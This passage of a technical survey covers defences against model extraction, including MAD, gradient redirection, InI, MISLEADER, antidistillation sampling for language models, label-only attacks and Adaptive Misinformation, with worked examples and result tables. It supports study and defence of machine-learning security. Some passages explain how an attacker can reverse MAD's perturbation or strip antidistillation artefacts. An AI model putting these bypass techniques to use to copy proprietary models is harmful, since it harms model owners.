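Ordinary gradient methods solve this problem badly, since the objective rises in every direction from the honest answer and the search easily ends in a poor local maximum. Orekondy and colleagues use a shortcut:

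1. Take the $K$ one-class vectors, each of which gives a single class probability 1, and compute how far each would turn the step.
2. Keep the one that turns it furthest, $y^*$.
3. Mix it into the honest answer, $\tilde{y} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,y^*$, with the largest weight that respects the limit:

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert y-y^*\rVert_1}\right)$$

The published pseudocode has max in place of min. Taken literally, that would discard the honest answer on every query.

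### A worked example

Consider a surrogate with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and three classes with scores $w_1$, $w_2$ and $-(w_1+w_2)$. Both parameters are still zero, so each class has probability one third. The rows of $G$ are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The target's unaltered answer is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), which produces the step (0.75, 0.10), so the attacker raises $w_1$ a lot and $w_2$ a little.

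The solver tries the three one-class vectors:

| One-class answer | Resulting step | Angle from honest step | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, 0) | 8° | 0.02 |
| Class 2 | (0, 1) | 82° | 1.74 |
| Class 3 | (−1, −1) | 143° | 3.59 |

Class 3 is the most damaging. Its vector lies at a distance of 1.90 from the honest answer, so a limit of 0.5 allows a weight of 0.263, and a limit of 1.0 allows 0.526:

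| Limit ε | Returned answer | Resulting step | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.589, 0.111, 0.300) | (0.289, −0.189) | 41° |
| 1.0 | (0.379, 0.071, 0.550) | (−0.171, −0.479) | 117° |

At the lower limit, the customer still gets the right top label, and the attacker still raises $w_1$ but now lowers $w_2$. At the higher limit, the attacker lowers both parameters, which makes the surrogate worse on this example. But the top label also changes to class 3, so the customer gets a wrong answer.

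The shortcut does not find the best answer. With the same limit of 0.5, the answer (0.70, 0, 0.30) would turn the step by 44 degrees, because it takes probability from class 2 first instead of shrinking classes 1 and 2 in proportion.

### One step in place of a whole training run

The owner really wants the finished surrogate to be poor, and a single misdirected step matters only if it contributes to that. Written out in full, the owner's problem is

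$$\max_{\tilde{y}_1,\dots,\tilde{y}_B} L_{\text{test}}(w^*) \quad\text{where}\quad w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{B} L\big(F(x_i;w),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

with the same limit $\varepsilon$ on every answer. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the surrogate's loss on the task that the owner cares about. This is *bi-level optimisation*: the outer problem, choosing the answers, depends on the solution of an inner problem, the attacker's training. To score a single set of candidate answers, the owner would have to train a surrogate from start to finish, on queries that have mostly not arrived yet.

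The same structure occurs in data poisoning, where someone corrupts a training set to damage models trained on it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes data poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds as well as they can. The roles are reversed in model extraction, where the owner poisons the data and the attacker trains on it. Because a real attacker may clean the data first or use a training method that the owner did not foresee, Hartman and colleagues replace the inner problem with the best result that the attacker could get from any method in a given set.

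MAD is bi-level only in that it approximates this problem. It handles one query at a time and replaces the attacker's training run with a single gradient step from the stand-in's random parameters. This step is exact only for a surrogate identical to the stand-in, and nothing ensures that the errors on different queries accumulate. Experiments are needed to show whether such a crude approximation works.

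### Results

Orekondy and colleagues reran their attacks on the six classifiers with MAD protecting them. On MNIST, the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets surrogate fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, and the accuracy of a surrogate trained with the top-3 variant of Jacobian-based augmentation fell from 87.3% to 35.7%. The target lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On CUB200, the Knockoff Nets surrogate fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the target lost two points.

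MAD changes the probabilities a lot even though accuracy falls only slightly. When the target is nearly certain, MAD moves $\varepsilon/2$ from the top class to one wrong class, so the top label stays the same until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 1. Many of the useful settings are just below that point. Orekondy and colleagues give 0.95 to 0.99 as reasonable limits on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST a total change of 0.95 lowered the surrogate's accuracy to just under 80%. At 0.95, when the target is nearly certain of a digit, MAD returns a probability of about 0.53 for that digit and gives nearly all the rest to one wrong digit.

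Reverse Sigmoid and random noise distort the answers even more for the same protection. They needed a total change of about 1.5 to bring the MNIST surrogate under 80%. Reverse Sigmoid spreads the probability it takes from the top class over all the others, while MAD puts it where it should most misdirect the attacker's training. Entropy measures how evenly an answer spreads its probability. At a total change of 1.0 on MNIST, Reverse Sigmoid answers had a mean entropy of 3.02, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, while MAD-argmax answers had 1.79.

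**How far the steps turn.** Orekondy and colleagues also measured the angles during training. For this test they gave the defence the surrogate's real parameters, so that the angles were as large as MAD could make them. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon$ near 1, the mean turn was 24.9 degrees. Only at $\varepsilon = 2$, where the defence may replace the answer entirely, did it exceed 90 degrees, reaching 114.7, and the surrogate's test loss then rose. When the defence had to rely on a stand-in, the mean turn at $\varepsilon = 1$ was between 34 and 38 degrees on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. (These figures are not comparable with the 24.9 degrees, because the attacker trained differently.)

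A training step that is 25 degrees off still makes 91% of the progress of a step of the same length in the right direction, so at usable settings MAD does not reverse the attacker's training. The drop in accuracy probably comes more from where the training ends, since a surrogate that fits its data well will learn the false answers.

Two simplified versions of MAD were tested on MNIST to see whether the gradient matters. The first, which mixes in a randomly chosen one-class vector, performed poorly. The second replaces $G$ with the identity matrix, so it changes the direction of the answer itself and ignores the surrogate's parameters. It did slightly better than the first but worse than MAD. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that the gradient information is crucial, even though it comes from a surrogate.

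The most effective countermeasure in these tests was to train on the top label alone, which defeated MAD-argmax and weakened plain MAD. Attackers gained little from changing the architecture or optimiser, or from repeating queries, even with random crops and flips of each image. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), however, lists averaging over altered copies of an input among the standard ways to recover unpoisoned answers.

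Undoing the mixing takes only arithmetic, but Orekondy and colleagues did not test an attacker who does this. Whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, the chosen class gains exactly $\varepsilon/2$ and all the other classes shrink by the same factor. In the worked example, an attacker who knows that the limit is 0.5 can subtract 0.25 from the third probability, leaving 0.05, and scale up the other two until the total is 1, which restores (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The attacker has to guess which of the $K$ classes gained, but if the answer is otherwise confident, a second-highest probability just above $\varepsilon/2$ is an obvious candidate.

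### Gradient redirection

Mazeika and colleagues change the objective so that they can solve it exactly. Instead of maximising an angle, the owner chooses a target direction $z$ in the space of the surrogate's parameters and pushes the training step as far along it as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde{y}} \ \langle G^\top\tilde{y},\, z\rangle = \max_{\tilde{y}} \ \langle \tilde{y},\, Gz\rangle$$

The constraints are the same as for MAD. $Gz$ contains one number per class, which is the value of giving probability to that class. Because the objective is linear, moving a unit of probability from one class to another always gains the difference between their values. The best trade is therefore from the least valuable class to the most valuable one:

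1. Sort the classes by value.
2. Add $\varepsilon/2$ to the most valuable class, or as much as it takes to reach 1.
3. Remove the same amount from the least valuable class. If that class runs out, continue with the next least valuable.

Mazeika and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible answer. The slowest step is sorting, which takes time proportional to $K \log K$.

In the worked example, let $z$ point directly against the honest step, at (−0.75, −0.10). The three classes then have the values −0.75, −0.10 and 0.85. With a limit of 0.5, the algorithm moves 0.25 from class 1 to class 3 and returns (0.55, 0.15, 0.30). This turns the step by 39 degrees, slightly less than MAD does, but it also shortens the step, and the part that still points in the honest direction shrinks by 70%, compared with 65% for MAD. In tests on real networks, gradient redirection beat MAD on both measures.

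The full defence, GRAD², also differs from MAD in using the same target direction for every query. This direction is a vector of ones, which pushes all of the surrogate's parameters upwards. It has no special meaning, but keeping it constant makes the errors from different queries accumulate, whereas they can cancel out when each query has its own direction, as in MAD. The constant direction did considerably better in a direct comparison.

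GRAD² also trains the stand-in, using the attacker's queries and the target's answers, and stops after 10 of 50 passes through the data. Orekondy and colleagues had found that a random stand-in worked better than a trained one. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this was because the earlier trained stand-ins had learned from the owner's training data. In their own tests, perturbations computed on random stand-ins transferred very poorly to real surrogates, while stand-ins trained on the attacker's queries gave a much stronger defence.

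The table shows the surrogate's error rate in per cent when the average total change is 0.5. The attacker queried with ImageNet pictures chosen to resemble the target's classes. "Random" moves probability to a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Dataset | No defence | Random | Reverse Sigmoid | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
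| CUB200 | 40.3 | 50.7 | 45.9 | 51.7 | 55.6 |

MAD beat Reverse Sigmoid on all three datasets, but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. It also barely beat the random version on CIFAR-10 and CUB200, which casts doubt on how much a random stand-in's gradient contributes. MAD did better when Mazeika and colleagues instead fixed how much accuracy the target could lose. With one extra point of error in the target, MAD raised the CIFAR-10 surrogate's error to 12.6%, and GRAD² raised it to 16.4%.

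GRAD² had an advantage in these tests that few owners would have, because Mazeika and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch. The owner can then train the stand-in on them before answering. In practice queries arrive one by one, mixed with those of ordinary customers, and the owner may not know there is an attack. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* makes the same criticism and adds that the machine serving the predictions would also need enough computing power to train the stand-in.

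### Computing cost

MAD runs one backward pass per class through the stand-in to get the rows of $G$, so its computation grows with the number of classes. Gradient redirection needs only the product $Gz$, which it gets by differentiating through a first backward pass ("double backpropagation"). This takes about as much computation as three additional forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

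The table shows the average time per query in milliseconds. Orekondy and colleagues measured the first two columns, and Mazeika and colleagues measured the last two. The two groups used different networks and graphics cards, so the two pairs of columns are not comparable.

| Dataset | Classes | Target alone | Target with MAD | MAD (retest) | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.9 | 6.5 | – | – |
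| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.9 | 8.6 | 150 | 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.2 | 69 | 1,210 | 280 |
| CUB200 | 200 | 4.5 | 447 | 2,660 | 420 |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 4.9 | 816 | – | – |

On Caltech256, MAD made each answer about 165 times slower. A more efficient stand-in reduced the time to 300 milliseconds, still about 60 times slower than the undefended target. Large batches add to the delay because the official code processes their queries one at a time (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *Isolation and Induction*). For a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words, computing $G$ in full is infeasible.

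### Moving the defence into training

Guo and colleagues avoid the delay by training the target itself to give misleading answers. Their method, called InI, needs a stand-in only during training. Afterwards the target answers at its normal speed, whereas the other defences they timed took 2 to 25 times as long. The target learns from three losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{ben}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{iso}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{ind}}$$

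- $L_{\text{ben}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the owner's training data, which keeps the target accurate.
- $L_{\text{iso}}$, the isolation loss, is MAD's idea in a new place. It compares the stand-in's training step on the target's answer with its step on the true label, and penalises the target when the two point in similar directions.
- $L_{\text{ind}}$, the induction loss, applies to images from an unrelated dataset. It rewards the target for giving answers that the stand-in already gives, so that there is little left to learn from them.

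The losses conflict because $L_{\text{ben}}$ pulls the answer towards the true label, while $L_{\text{iso}}$ pushes the answer's effect away from that label. When two of the gradients oppose each other, a technique called PCGrad removes the part of one that works against the other. Even with PCGrad, training took 12 times as long as for an undefended target.

The table shows the accuracy of Knockoff Nets surrogates, in per cent, for defences tuned to cost the target roughly the same accuracy.

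| Dataset | No defence | MAD | InI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.3 | 89.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 71.6 | 68.8 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.9 | 37.4 | 9.7 |

MAD's result on MNIST differs greatly from the 69.8% that Orekondy and colleagues reported. The main reason is probably that Guo and colleagues chose a setting at which MAD did not measurably reduce the target's accuracy, while in the original result it reduced accuracy by up to one percentage point. An owner's choice of $\varepsilon$ can thus determine whether MAD protects a model at all.

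InI's large gains depend on the attacker's queries being out-of-distribution, or unlike the data the target was trained to handle. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with similar data and enough queries will generally succeed. Against Jacobian-based augmentation, which starts from a few of the target's own training images, InI reduced the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 26.2% to 24.2%, while MAD reduced it to 18.7%. The results also vary with the target's architecture. On CIFAR-10, the Knockoff Nets surrogate reached 69.5% accuracy when the target was a ResNet-18 but only 15.2% with a VGG-16.

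InI leaves its stand-in untrained, as MAD does. Guo and colleagues tried training the stand-in and the target together, each against the other, which would have come closer to the full bi-level problem, but they call this approach "almost unusable". With one setting the surrogate still reached 77.2% on CIFAR-10, and with another the target's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 65.0%.

### Defences that simulate the attacker's training

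Later work did get such a scheme to run. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, replace the target with a defended model $d$, which should stay close to the target $f_t$ on ordinary inputs while making a poor teacher:

$$\max_{d}\ \big[\,U(f_t, d; P) - \lambda\, U(f_s, f_t; Q)\,\big] \quad\text{where}\quad f_s = \arg\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\, L\big(f(x), d(x)\big)$$

$U$ measures how similar two models' answers are, on the owner's data $P$ or on the attacker's queries $Q$. The surrogate $f_s$ is the model the attacker trains on $d$'s answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the owner gives to stopping the attacker. Since the owner does not know $Q$, Cheng and colleagues use cropped, rotated and recoloured versions of the training images instead. They alternate between updating a stand-in for $f_s$ to imitate $d$ and updating $d$ to be harder to imitate.

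The procedure solves a slightly different problem from the formula's, because it measures how badly the stand-in matches $d$ rather than the original target. It also keeps the stand-in from one round to the next and never trains it from scratch. It is still much closer to the full problem than MAD's single step from random parameters.

MISLEADER averages the answers of three models with different architectures. On CIFAR-10, a data-free attack with 20 million queries produced a surrogate with 87.4% accuracy when the target was undefended. MAD at a limit of 1.0 reduced this to 78.1%, gradient redirection to 79.3% and MISLEADER to 40.7%. MISLEADER's own accuracy was slightly higher than the original target's. Some of the gain may come from combining architectures, since surrogates copied a single defended model best when they shared its architecture. The advantage was smaller against Knockoff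 Nets, for which Cheng and colleagues report improvements of more than five points over other defences "in many cases".

*HoneypotNet* (2025) uses bi-level optimisation to plant a hidden flaw in the copy rather than to lower its accuracy. The owner adds a special output layer to the target and repeatedly simulates an extraction by training a stand-in on that layer's answers for a few passes. The owner then looks for a pattern that makes the stand-in predict a chosen class when added to any image, and adjusts the layer so that real surrogates will learn the same weakness. Mazeika and colleagues had already shown that gradient redirection can make a surrogate give a chosen label to one secret image, but only with access to the surrogate's parameters.

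### The same idea in language models

Most recent work on poisoned answers concerns language models, whose written-out reasoning makes good training data for competitors. A language model picks each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, so it resembles a classifier with a very large number of classes. The attacker usually sees only the chosen tokens, so the owner can influence the attacker's training only by changing which tokens the model picks.

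Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, ask how much one training step on a given token would increase a stand-in's loss on some task, such as solving mathematics problems. For a very small step, the increase is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, and a finite difference approximates it:

$$\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log p(k;\theta) \big\rangle \approx \frac{\log p\big(k;\,\theta + h\,\nabla\ell(\theta)\big) - \log p(k;\theta)}{h}$$

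Here $\theta$ stands for the stand-in's parameters, $\ell$ for its loss on the task, $p(k;\theta)$ for the probability it gives token $k$, and $h$ for a small number. The left-hand side is the value vector $Gz$ of gradient redirection, with the loss gradient as the target direction. The owner computes that gradient once and stores a slightly shifted copy of the stand-in. Two forward passes per token then give the values for the whole vocabulary, whereas MAD would need a backward pass for each entry. The target model multiplies these values by a chosen strength and adds them to its log-probabilities before it picks a token.

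On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the defended target could stay 70% accurate while surrogates trained on its reasoning did worse than before that training. Making the target's choices more random had the same effect on surrogates only when the target's own accuracy fell to 20%.

This result holds less well against stronger attackers. The altered text often contains repeated passages, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting them before training made surrogates significantly more accurate, without extra queries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage almost disappeared when the attacker then trained the surrogate with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, unless the defence was so strong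 that the target's own answers were very bad. A one-step method predicts only the effect of the next update, so it offers no protection against later training on other data.

Some later defences try to avoid the visible damage or the computation per token. Hartman and colleagues delete influential sentences from the finished reasoning, which needs no stand-in and does not change the final answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) moves the stand-in into training, much as InI did for MAD.

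*ADS-C* (2026) brings antidistillation sampling back to classifiers and guarantees that the top label never changes. The defence reduced the surrogate's agreement with the target from 0.83 to 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.49 to 0.31 on CIFAR-100. The guarantee also helps an attacker who knows about it, because they can trust that every top label is the target's own. When the two leading classes are nearly tied, the defence returns the unaltered probabilities as well, and these answers reveal the most about where the target's class boundaries lie.

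## What remains when the attacker uses only the top label

Training on the top label alone works against any accuracy-preserving defence, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The argument against such defences is short:

1. The defence leaves the top label correct, because customers rely on it.
2. The attacker can discard the probabilities and keep the labels.
3. A surrogate trained on labels alone can be nearly as good as one trained on honest probabilities.
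4. The defence therefore delays extraction but does not prevent it.

Steps 1 and 2 hold almost by definition, although Reverse Sigmoid changed 15% of the labels on CIFAR-10. Step 3 depends on experiments whose results differ widely.

### Training on labels alone

The attacker replaces the returned vector with one that gives the top label $c$ probability 1. The cross-entropy loss on an input $x$ then becomes $-\log F(x;w)_c$.

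In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the honest probabilities produced a gradient of −0.16 for cat, +0.06 for fox and +0.10 for dog. With the label alone, the gradient is −0.50, +0.30 and +0.20. Both steps raise the score for cat, but the label-only step lowers fox more than dog, even though the target gives fox a higher probability than dog. The attacker can still learn that cats resemble foxes from other cat-like pictures that the target labels "fox", but this takes more pictures.

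An accuracy-preserving defence changes the probabilities but not the top label, so it never protects a model better than returning the top label alone would. Its only advantage over that simpler policy is that customers may find some use for the altered probabilities.

### How much the probabilities are worth

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who trained on the probabilities returned by Reverse Sigmoid reached an agreement of 0.40 after 19,200 queries. Training on only the top labels from the same number of queries raised this to 0.78. An attacker with unaltered probabilities needed 4,800 queries to reach the same agreement, so the defence quadrupled the number of queries required.

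Lee and colleagues report a much larger factor on MNIST. With probabilities, the attacker reached 97% agreement using 300 images. With labels alone, it took 19,200 images, 64 times as many, to reach 96%. However, this comparison is made at high agreement, where each further percentage point takes many more images.

The factor of 64 is also hard to reconcile with *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), which compared labels and probabilities on MNIST and traffic signs. With 5 to 50 images per class, using probabilities instead of labels raised agreement by 0 to 3 percentage points. Using ten times as many images raised it by 23 points on MNIST and 29 on traffic signs. The two research groups used different networks and training methods, which may explain part of the difference.

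Orekondy and colleagues found that, with 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries, discarding the probabilities lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 0.2% on CIFAR-10 but by 23.4% on CUB200. The number of classes probably explains much of this gap, since 50,000 labels average 5,000 per class over CIFAR-10's ten classes but only 250 over CUB200's 200 bird species. A single label also leaves out more when there are many similar classes. In an example from *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang and colleagues, 2021), a bird classifier assigned an ImageNet picture 13.6% for Anna's hummingbird and 11.7% for common yellowthroat, but an attacker who saw only the top label would not know that the two were close.

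The choice of query images also matters. Orekondy and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model with images from CIFAR-100, a closely related dataset. Other attacks on CIFAR-10 models lost far more without probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues collected published results, and the table shows, in percentages, the results of attacks that used the same number of queries with and without probabilities.

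| Query images | Queries | Measure | With probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | Agreement | 77.3 | 64.2 |
| Unrelated photographs (a second attack) | 10,000 | Agreement | 77.8 | 75.4 |
| Unrelated photographs (Atli and colleagues) | 100,000 | Accuracy | 88.2 | 53.6 |
| Generated images | 8 million | Accuracy | 91.2 | 84.5 |
| Generated images (a second attack) | 20 million | Accuracy | 91.3 | 78.7 |

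The six papers in their review that compared the two kinds of answer directly all found probabilities better. But the gap narrows when the attacker has images like the target's own training data. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Oliynyk and colleagues reached 84.2% agreement from labels alone, against 91.4% for the best attack with probabilities. With 4,000 to 5,000 images, the figures were 89.2% and 94.0%. Another attack that used probabilities reached only 82.3% accuracy with 1,000 images, less than the 84.5% that Oliynyk and colleagues got from labels. Good training can thus make up for the missing probabilities. (The targets in these comparisons differed slightly.)

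Whether labels are nearly as good as probabilities also depends on what the attacker wants. Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities helped with adversarial examples far more than with agreement. With 50 images per class, traffic-sign examples meant to make the target model choose one particular wrong class succeeded 25% of the time when the surrogate was trained on labels, and 35% when it was trained on probabilities. On MNIST, where any wrong class counted as success, the figures were 48% and 65%. A defence that forces attackers to rely on labels may therefore make a copy less useful for producing adversarial examples even when it barely lowers agreement.

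High agreement can also hide other differences. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* found that surrogates with similar agreement could vary considerably in, for example, how fairly they treated different groups of people. The copy may therefore be a poor substitute for a buyer who needs more than the right label on most inputs.

### Attacks designed for labels

Early label-only attackers simply ran existing attacks with less information. *Black-Box Dissector* was an attempt to win back some of what the label leaves out, in two ways:

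- **Erasing part of the picture.** The attacker uses the surrogate to estimate which region of an image led to the top label, covers that region with random values and queries the target again. If the hummingbird disappears and the target answers "common yellowthroat", the attacker has found the second class. If the label stays the same, the surrogate was looking at the wrong region, and training on both versions corrects it.
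- **Averaging the surrogate's own answers.** The attacker takes images that the target has never labelled, erases random parts of each one several times, and averages the surrogate's predictions. The average serves as a set of probabilities for further training. This costs no queries and makes the surrogate less likely to memorise individual labels, some of which are wrong.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent after 30,000 queries with ImageNet pictures. The target returned only labels.

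| Dataset | Classes | Target | Best earlier attack | *Black-Box Dissector* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.6 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 96.5 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 78.4 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| CUB200 | 200 | 77.1 | 34.6 | 44.4 |

The gain was largest on the bird species, but that surrogate still had only 58% of its target's accuracy, compared with 88% on CIFAR-10. More recently, Raj et al. (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, also use a surrogate to supply the missing probabilities. They train a first copy on the target's labels and then use its probabilities to help train a second. They assume that the attacker queries with medical images freely available online.

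A separate line of research treats extraction as code-breaking and tries to recover the parameters of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, the boundary between two labels consists of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches on or off. An attacker who locates enough bends can group those that belong to the same unit and calculate its weights, up to an unknown common factor that may be positive or negative. The attacker then moves on to the next layer.

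Finding each unit's sign was the main obstacle. A method from 2024 needed exponential time, and a faster one from 2025 had to follow the boundary from 100 to 1,000 starting points per unit. Ito, Miura and Todo instead compare angles at about 50 bends that the attacker has usually found already, and the comparison takes no further queries (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). They extracted networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and the copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

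These networks had only 16 units per layer and four or six hidden layers. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit any numbers as input, so the method does not yet threaten a commercial image classifier. But it supports the argument in principle, since labels alone were enough to recover nearly all of the network's weights. The attacker can never recover the overall scale of the scores from labels. Doubling every score leaves each label unchanged but makes the classifier more confident, so a copy that matches every label may still give the wrong probabilities.

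### Defences that change the label

The argument does not apply to a defence that may change the top label. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues found that an attacker who used only labels could recover up to all of the surrogate's original accuracy against Reverse Sigmoid and MAD-argmax, which keep the top label. Against plain MAD, which may change it, the same attacker still lost 9 percentage points of accuracy.

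MAD's formula suggests why customers suffer less from these changes. Suppose MAD moves probability to a class that had almost none. The top label then survives only if its honest probability satisfies

$$y_{\max} > \frac{\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}$$

With a limit $\varepsilon$ of 0.8, the target's confidence must be at least 67%, and with 0.95, at least 90%. A target is usually more confident about its customers' pictures than about unrelated ones, so most of the wrong labels should go to the attacker.

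*Black-Box Dissector* tested this on CIFAR-10 with a target that returned only labels. At a limit of 0.8, MAD reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets surrogate from 74.4% to 58.0% and lowered the target's own accuracy by two percentage points. With the attack designed for labels, the surrogate's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.2%. Without the averaging step, it fell to 76.5%, which suggests that the surrogate's own predictions help to correct the false labels.

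The same experiments included Adaptive Misinformation, which gives false answers when the target's confidence is low. Its strictest setting reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 55.0% for Knockoff Nets and 74.4% for the attack designed for labels, but it also reduced the target's own accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1%.

Oliynyk and colleagues tested two other defences that changed about 1% of the target's labels, and found that the surrogates lost no more than 1% in most cases. They conclude that no current defence of this kind can stop a label-only attack on an image classifier. But they limited the changes to 1%, so their evidence does not support so broad a conclusion.

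*D-ADD* returns random labels to any account whose recent queries look suspicious. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the accuracy of a label-only, data-free attack from 89.0% to 10.2%, which is no better than guessing, without a measurable loss for the target. This result depends on recognising the attacker, and someone with thousands of accounts might evade detection. An attacker with 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images could also train a surrogate to 70.5% accuracy on those alone.

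### When delay is enough

Defenders can reply that forcing the attacker to make more queries is itself protection. More queries cost more money and raise the risk of detection, and Juuti and colleagues point out that they may also require natural images the attacker does not have.

The price is the weakest of these deterrents. At the prices Lee and colleagues quoted in 2018, 1 to 10 dollars per 1,000 queries, the extra 14,400 queries on CIFAR-10 would have cost between 14 and 144 dollars, and the attacker pays only once. A shortage of images can be a real obstacle, for example when the target classifies medical records or employees' faces. The attacker may then have to obtain four times as many records to make four times as many queries.

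The size of the delay also varies by task. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) compared random queries that returned only labels with queries that also returned the nearest point with the opposite label. To bring the error down to 2%, the label-only attacker needed 5 times as many queries on the easier topic and image tasks and 200 times as many on harder text classification. (This extra information is different from probabilities, so the factors do not measure the effect of Reverse Sigmoid.)

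Better attacks can remove the delay. One earlier data-free attack used 20 million label-only queries to reach 78.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.5% with 10,000 queries. They used images from a public image generator and chose those the surrogate could learn most from. Choosing images this way did not help consistently with 5,000 queries or fewer.

Delay therefore protects a model when label-only training needs more queries or data than the attacker can get, for example because of a strict quota or a shortage of suitable images. This is most plausible for a model with many similar classes and least plausible for a ten-class image model, where suitable pictures are easy to find.

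### What each defence needs from the answer

A classifier computes probabilities even when it returns only a label, so the defender can use them without revealing them. The table separates what the defender uses from what the attacker sees. The results in *Black-Box Dissector* show that Adaptive Misinformation can change label-only answers, although *D-ADD* lists it as inapplicable to them.

| Defence | Answers the attacker is expected to train on | Effect on label-only answers | Does the defender need probabilities? |
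|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Sigmoid | Full probabilities | None intended, though some labels change | Yes |
| ModelGuard-S | Full probabilities | None | Yes |
| MAD-argmax | Full probabilities | None | Yes, and a stand-in model |
| MAD | Full probabilities | Changes labels when the target is unsure | Yes, and a stand-in model |
| GRAD² | Full probabilities | Can change labels when the target is unsure | Yes, and a stand-in model trained on the attacker's queries |
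| Adaptive Misinformation | Full probabilities | Can change labels when the target is unsure | Yes, to decide which answers to falsify |
| PRADA | Labels or probabilities | None, because it examines the queries | No |
| D-ADD | Labels or probabilities | Random labels for suspicious accounts | Yes, and the target's internal features |

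## Adaptive Misinformation: false answers to out-of-distribution queries

Adaptive Misinformation (AM) gives false answers only to queries that look unlike the target model's training data. Reverse Sigmoid and MAD alter everyone's answers, so their changes must be small enough for ordinary customers to tolerate. Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi, who proposed AM in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that the attacks known at the time all used unfamiliar inputs. Knockoff Nets sends unrelated photographs, and Jacobian-based augmentation sends artificially altered images. An owner who can recognise such queries can make the answers to them as false as they like, with little effect on other customers.

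### Which inputs are out-of-distribution

Let $P$ be the probability distribution that the owner's training data came from. An input is in-distribution if it also comes from $P$, and out-of-distribution if it comes from some other distribution. Strictly, the terms describe where an input came from, but a detector sees only the input itself and has to judge how typical it is of $P$. Suppose the target sorts photographs of dogs into breeds:

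- **A cat** is out-of-distribution, because $P$ contains only dogs. No answer would be correct. Kariyappa and Qureshi use this as their example of an attack.
- **A blurred dog** has a correct answer, but if the training photographs were all sharp, it is out-of-distribution too. This is called covariate shift: the inputs look different while the labels keep their meaning.
- **A breed absent from training** is out-of-distribution and has no correct answer, yet the photograph may look much more like the training data than the blurred one does.
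- **A customer who sends only beagles** sends in-distribution photographs, but the mix of classes differs from the training data. Only someone who looks at many queries together can see this.

Honest customers may well send the last three. Being out-of-distribution is therefore a sign of an attack and not a definition of one.

### How AM chooses an answer

AM measures how typical an input is by the target's highest posterior probability, $y_{\max}$ (the maximum softmax probability), and treats a query as in-distribution if $y_{\max}$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Classifiers tend to be more confident about inputs similar to their training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, benign test images mostly produced high $y_{\max}$ values, while queries from both attacks produced lower ones.

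To widen this gap, the owner trains the target with *outlier exposure*. The training set gains a collection of unrelated inputs $D_{\text{out}}$, on which the target should give every class the same probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[L(f(x'),\mathcal{U})\big]$$

$L$ is cross-entropy, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. With three classes, predicting (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for an outlier gives a loss of 2.03, while an even split gives the lowest possible loss, 1.10.

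The false answers come from a second network $\hat f$, which the owner trains to be wrong. Its loss, reverse cross-entropy, is ordinary cross-entropy applied to $1-\hat f(x)$. For an image whose true class is $c$, this is

$$-\log\big(1-\hat f(x)_c\big)$$

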